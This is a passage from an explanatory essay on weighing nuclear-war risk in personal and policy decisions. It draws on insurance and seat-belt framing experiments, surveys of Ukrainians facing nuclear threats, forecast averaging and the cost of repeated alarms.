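One more person also doesn't necessarily add the average of 0.1 lives. If the campaign would have the same outcome without her, she adds nothing. But usually nobody knows how many supporters are enough. If the number needed is equally likely to be anything up to two million, each extra person has a one in two million chance of making the campaign succeed. With 100,000 lives a year at stake, that chance is worth 0.05 expected lives, half the average.

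A harder problem is that nobody knows how a campaign affects the risk. Even a 1% chance that it works as described would save an expected 0.001 lives per person a year, worth $10,000, which would justify a few evenings of work. But a campaign might also make war more likely, perhaps by persuading an enemy that a government has lost its resolve. If the chance of reducing the risk is 51% and the chance of increasing it by the same amount is 49%, the expected benefit is 0.002 lives. If those chances are reversed, the campaign is expected to lose 0.002 lives, and she should not take part.

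Supporters of a larger arsenal could put the same 100 million deaths into their own calculation and conclude that they also have an overwhelming reason to march. When the stakes are this high, almost any probability, however small, seems to justify action, so the size of the danger doesn't determine which action to take. Past campaigns are of limited help because, although governments sometimes changed course after large protests, nobody has measured how much those changes reduced the chance of war.

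Governments have the lowest threshold because they can change nuclear policy directly. A programme costing $1 billion a year is worth its cost if it saves 100 expected lives a year. For a war that would kill 100 million people, that means reducing the yearly probability by only one in a million. The typical nuclear specialist estimates that the risk is thousands of times larger than that, so it is easily large enough to justify the spending. But governments usually lack proof that a particular hotline or treaty would reduce the risk by even one in a million.

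### How people treat small chances

Few people do calculations like these. In experiments and surveys about insurance, many seem to ignore a danger if its probability is low enough, however large the loss would be. The decision researcher Howard Kunreuther and others found this pattern among homeowners in areas prone to floods and earthquakes. Few bought insurance, even when the government paid most of the premium. Most didn't expect the government to help them after a disaster, and Slovic and colleagues report that they seemed not to have considered how they would recover.

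In a laboratory experiment, people managed an imaginary farm and could insure it against five hazards. Each policy cost $500, slightly more than the average loss it covered. Of the participants, 73% insured against a 1 in 4 chance of losing $1,980, but only 33% insured against a 1 in 500 chance of losing $247,500, enough to make them lose the farm. Standard insurance advice would be the opposite, since people can usually absorb the small loss themselves.

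This seems to conflict with the button-pressing experiment in Haifa, in which students who read the probabilities gave rare events too much weight. One difference is that those students faced a single choice, while the farmers had many decisions to make at once. Slovic and colleagues think people have "a finite reservoir of concern" and couldn't live productively if they worried about every unlikely disaster. Busy adults, much like the farmers, have many decisions competing for their attention.

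The public's stated estimates of the risk of nuclear war are not especially small. A one-in-three chance over a lifetime should be enough to concern most people. But people rarely consider their whole lifetime when making a decision. If the yearly risk is 1%, the chance that a war starts today is about 1 in 36,500, which somebody deciding what to do this evening can easily treat as zero.

Seat belts pose the same difficulty. In *Accident Probabilities and Seat Belt Usage* (1978), Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein calculated that about one car trip in 3.5 million ended in a death and one in 100,000 in a disabling injury. Buckling up hardly seems worth it for any one trip. Each safe trip also discourages belt use, because the driver who wore a belt put up with some discomfort for no visible benefit. But over 50 years of driving, or about 40,000 trips, the chances rise to about 1% for death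 and 33% for at least one disabling injury.

They showed one set of figures or the other to 79 people, mostly students.

| | Risk per trip | Risk over 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| Expected their seat belt use to change | 10% | 39% |
| Favoured a law requiring belts or air bags | 54% | 78% |

The study was small. It also had a serious flaw, because the groups read opposing arguments along with the numbers. People who saw the risk per trip read that seat belts were "just not necessary", while the others read that wearing them was quite important. The difference may therefore be due as much to the arguments as to the numbers. The participants also only predicted their own behaviour, but Slovic and colleagues later cited research in which television and radio messages about lifetime risk increased actual seat belt use.

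The cumulative nuclear risk is likewise higher over a longer period. A constant risk of 1% a year becomes about 39% over 50 years.

| Yearly risk | Over 10 years | Over 25 years | Over 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 0.5% | 1.2% | 2.5% |
| 0.25% | 2.5% | 6% | 12% |
| 0.5% | 5% | 12% | 22% |
| 1% | 10% | 22% | 39% |

Stating a risk over a longer period may not persuade people to act if the yearly risk is very low. Chicago Booth describes an experiment on flood risk by Chaudhry, Hand and Kunreuther. It suggested that presenting 1% a year as 10% over a decade could help to persuade people, but that presenting 0.1% a year as 1% over a decade might not be enough. Insurers could instead present the 0.1% risk as 18% over 200 years, but few people plan that far ahead. The researchers also warned that people may give such figures less weight if they think the risk changes over time, as the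 risk of nuclear war does.

The risk should also be measured over the period the decision covers. A 39% chance of war over 50 years is no stronger a reason to leave the city than the smaller chance over one month, because 600 months away, at $3,000 each, would cost $1.8 million. The longer period raises the cost as much as the risk. It does make a difference for things a person pays for once, such as a house with a basement, or for a treaty that could reduce the danger for decades. A campaigner can therefore fairly quote the 50-year figure to promote a treaty, but using it to sell a month in the countryside is misleading.

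### Accepting the risk for a cause

The rule assumes that people will trade safety against other things if the terms are good enough. Ukrainians have been living with an actual nuclear threat, and many of them refuse to give up their country's independence for safety.

In July 2022, Dill, Howlett and Muller-Crepon asked 1,160 Ukrainians to choose between pairs of strategies for the war (*At any cost*, 2024). The strategies differed in how many soldiers and civilians would die over the next three months, how likely a Russian nuclear strike was (0%, 5% or 15%), how much territory Ukraine would give up and who would govern it. The researchers varied these at random to estimate how much each one influenced people's choices. Respondents rejected political and territorial concessions regardless of the death toll or the risk of a nuclear strike, and 79% opposed every option that led to a Russian-controlled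 government.

In an Asia Times article, the researchers estimated that a nuclear attack would have to be certain to put people off a strategy as much as a Russian-controlled government did. The estimate goes far beyond the data, since the highest risk anyone considered was 15%.

*Do Ukrainians still prefer self-defense against Russia at any cost?* (Dill, Howlett and Müller-Crepon, 2026) followed up with higher risks, surveying 2,580 people between December 2024 and January 2025. Half of them considered the coming year instead of three months, with a nuclear risk of up to 45% and many more military deaths. Tripling the highest nuclear risk increased its effect on people's choices by only four percentage points. People were still 31 points less likely to choose a strategy if it led to a Russian-controlled government, compared with 36 points in 2022. Opposition to giving up Crimea, Donetsk and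 Luhansk had weakened more, from 20 points to 12, but it still outweighed the effect of the highest nuclear risk.

The respondents disliked the risk of a nuclear attack but mostly wouldn't accept Russian rule to reduce it. When two strategies offered the same territory and government, they paid much more attention to the likely harm. Other explanations are possible. A "nuclear strike" could mean one weapon on a battlefield, which might kill fewer people than another year of war or a brutal occupation. Some respondents may also not have believed the percentages. The surveys took place inside Ukraine, so they missed people who had already fled abroad.

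The results of an ordinary poll were similar. According to Ukrainska Pravda's *89% of Ukrainians ready to fight back* (2023), 95% of Ukrainians surveyed in November 2022 wanted to continue resisting if Russia kept bombing their cities, and 89% wanted to if it used tactical nuclear weapons.

People in countries that support Ukraine give the nuclear risk more weight than Ukrainians do. Rudolph, Haggerty and Thurner ran a similar experiment with 10,011 people in the United States, Britain, Germany, France and Italy (*Examining public support for Ukraine's defense against autocratic aggression*). A 10% risk of a nuclear strike on Ukraine made them nine percentage points less likely to choose a strategy. This was almost as large as the effect of the greatest loss of Ukrainian territory, or of Russian influence over Ukraine's government (11 points each). These people would not experience the attack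 or the occupation, which may make it easier for them to weigh one against the other. Russian nuclear threats may therefore influence Ukraine's supporters more than Ukrainians.

### Uncertain estimates and repeated alarms

Someone who can't tell whether the risk of staying is 24 micromorts or 370 can still make most decisions. Knowing where to shelter is worthwhile even at 24, while the risk would have to exceed 370 to justify selling a house at a $50,000 loss to avoid one dangerous month. The uncertainty matters only for actions that become worthwhile somewhere between the two, such as spending $3,000 on a month away.

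For those, the way she averages the estimates can decide the answer. If she thinks the two figures are equally likely to be right, her expected risk is their ordinary average, 197 micromorts, which makes leaving worth $1,970. Samotsvety used a geometric average, which gives less weight to high estimates and would put the risk at about 94 micromorts. This is a reasonable way to combine forecasters' opinions, but a single estimate close to zero can greatly lower the result. In March 2022 the group left out its highest and lowest estimates. Including them would have cut the result from 24 micromorts to about 3.

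Acting on every alarm is expensive even when each decision is sound. Suppose a city resident faces 20 serious nuclear alarms in her lifetime, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of an attack. If leaving the city is worth $5,000 to her each time and costs $3,000, she should leave all 20 times. She will spend $60,000, and there is a 98% chance that no attack ever comes. Her neighbours will think she wasted her money, and she may eventually think so too.

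*Insuring against catastrophic risks* (2023) used a hurricane game to test whether people who had paid for insurance without making a claim would feel this kind of regret and change what they bought next. In the game, 1,346 people in Florida imagined owning a $100,000 house for ten periods, each with a 1 in 25 chance of a hurricane that would do $50,000 of damage. At those odds, about two-thirds of players would get through all ten periods without a hurricane, so anyone who insured every time would most likely never make a claim.

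Officials who issue warnings also have to consider that each false alarm may make people trust the next warning less. If each one led a tenth of the people still responding to stop, only about 35% would respond after ten false alarms. An official who warned the city whenever the risk passed 1 in 1,700 might make the right decision each month, but most residents might ignore the warning and stay home if a missile came.
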